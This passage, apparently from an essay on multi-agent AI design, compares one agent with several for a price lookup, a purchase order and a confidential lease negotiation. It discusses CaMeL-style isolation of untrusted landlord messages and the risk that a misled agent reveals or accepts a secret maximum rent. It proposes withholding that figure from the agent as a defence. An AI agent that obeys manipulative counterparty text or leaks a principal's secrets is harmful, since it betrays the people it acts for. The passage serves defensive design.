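| Confidential lease | One agent can answer each offer at once, but must wait if it needs the manager's approval | A long negotiation fills the context and makes each reply more expensive | Fewest readers with one agent, but that agent also writes to the landlord |

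A single agent is the obvious choice for looking up the price of a chair. Delegation adds a chance that the orchestrator will ask about the wrong product, and a mistake would do little harm. If the manager wanted prices for 300 products, the results would soon crowd one agent's context, so it would make sense to split the products among several agents. Each should receive the product names exactly as the manager wrote them.

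The order also suits one agent, because its conditions depend on one another and the agent needs all of them when it pays. But the agent should not have unrestricted access to the account. The purchase is predictable enough to plan in advance, as in CaMeL, and its most important condition can be checked with simple arithmetic. A second agent that hasn't seen the earlier correspondence could check the final order for mistakes, as Cognition's reviewer does with code.

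The lease is the hardest of the three. Nobody can write the whole plan in advance, because each reply depends on the landlord's latest offer, and the landlord's messages are the untrusted text that CaMeL keeps away from the planner. Splitting the negotiation among several agents would let more of them see the highest acceptable rent, which is secret, and would risk contradictory offers. A single agent is therefore the better negotiator, but it doesn't need to know that rent. The manager can authorise it to agree to anything up to a lower figure and to check back if the landlord refuses. This delays the negotiation at the decisive moment, but even an agent that the landlord completely misleads can't reveal or accept a maximum it was never given.
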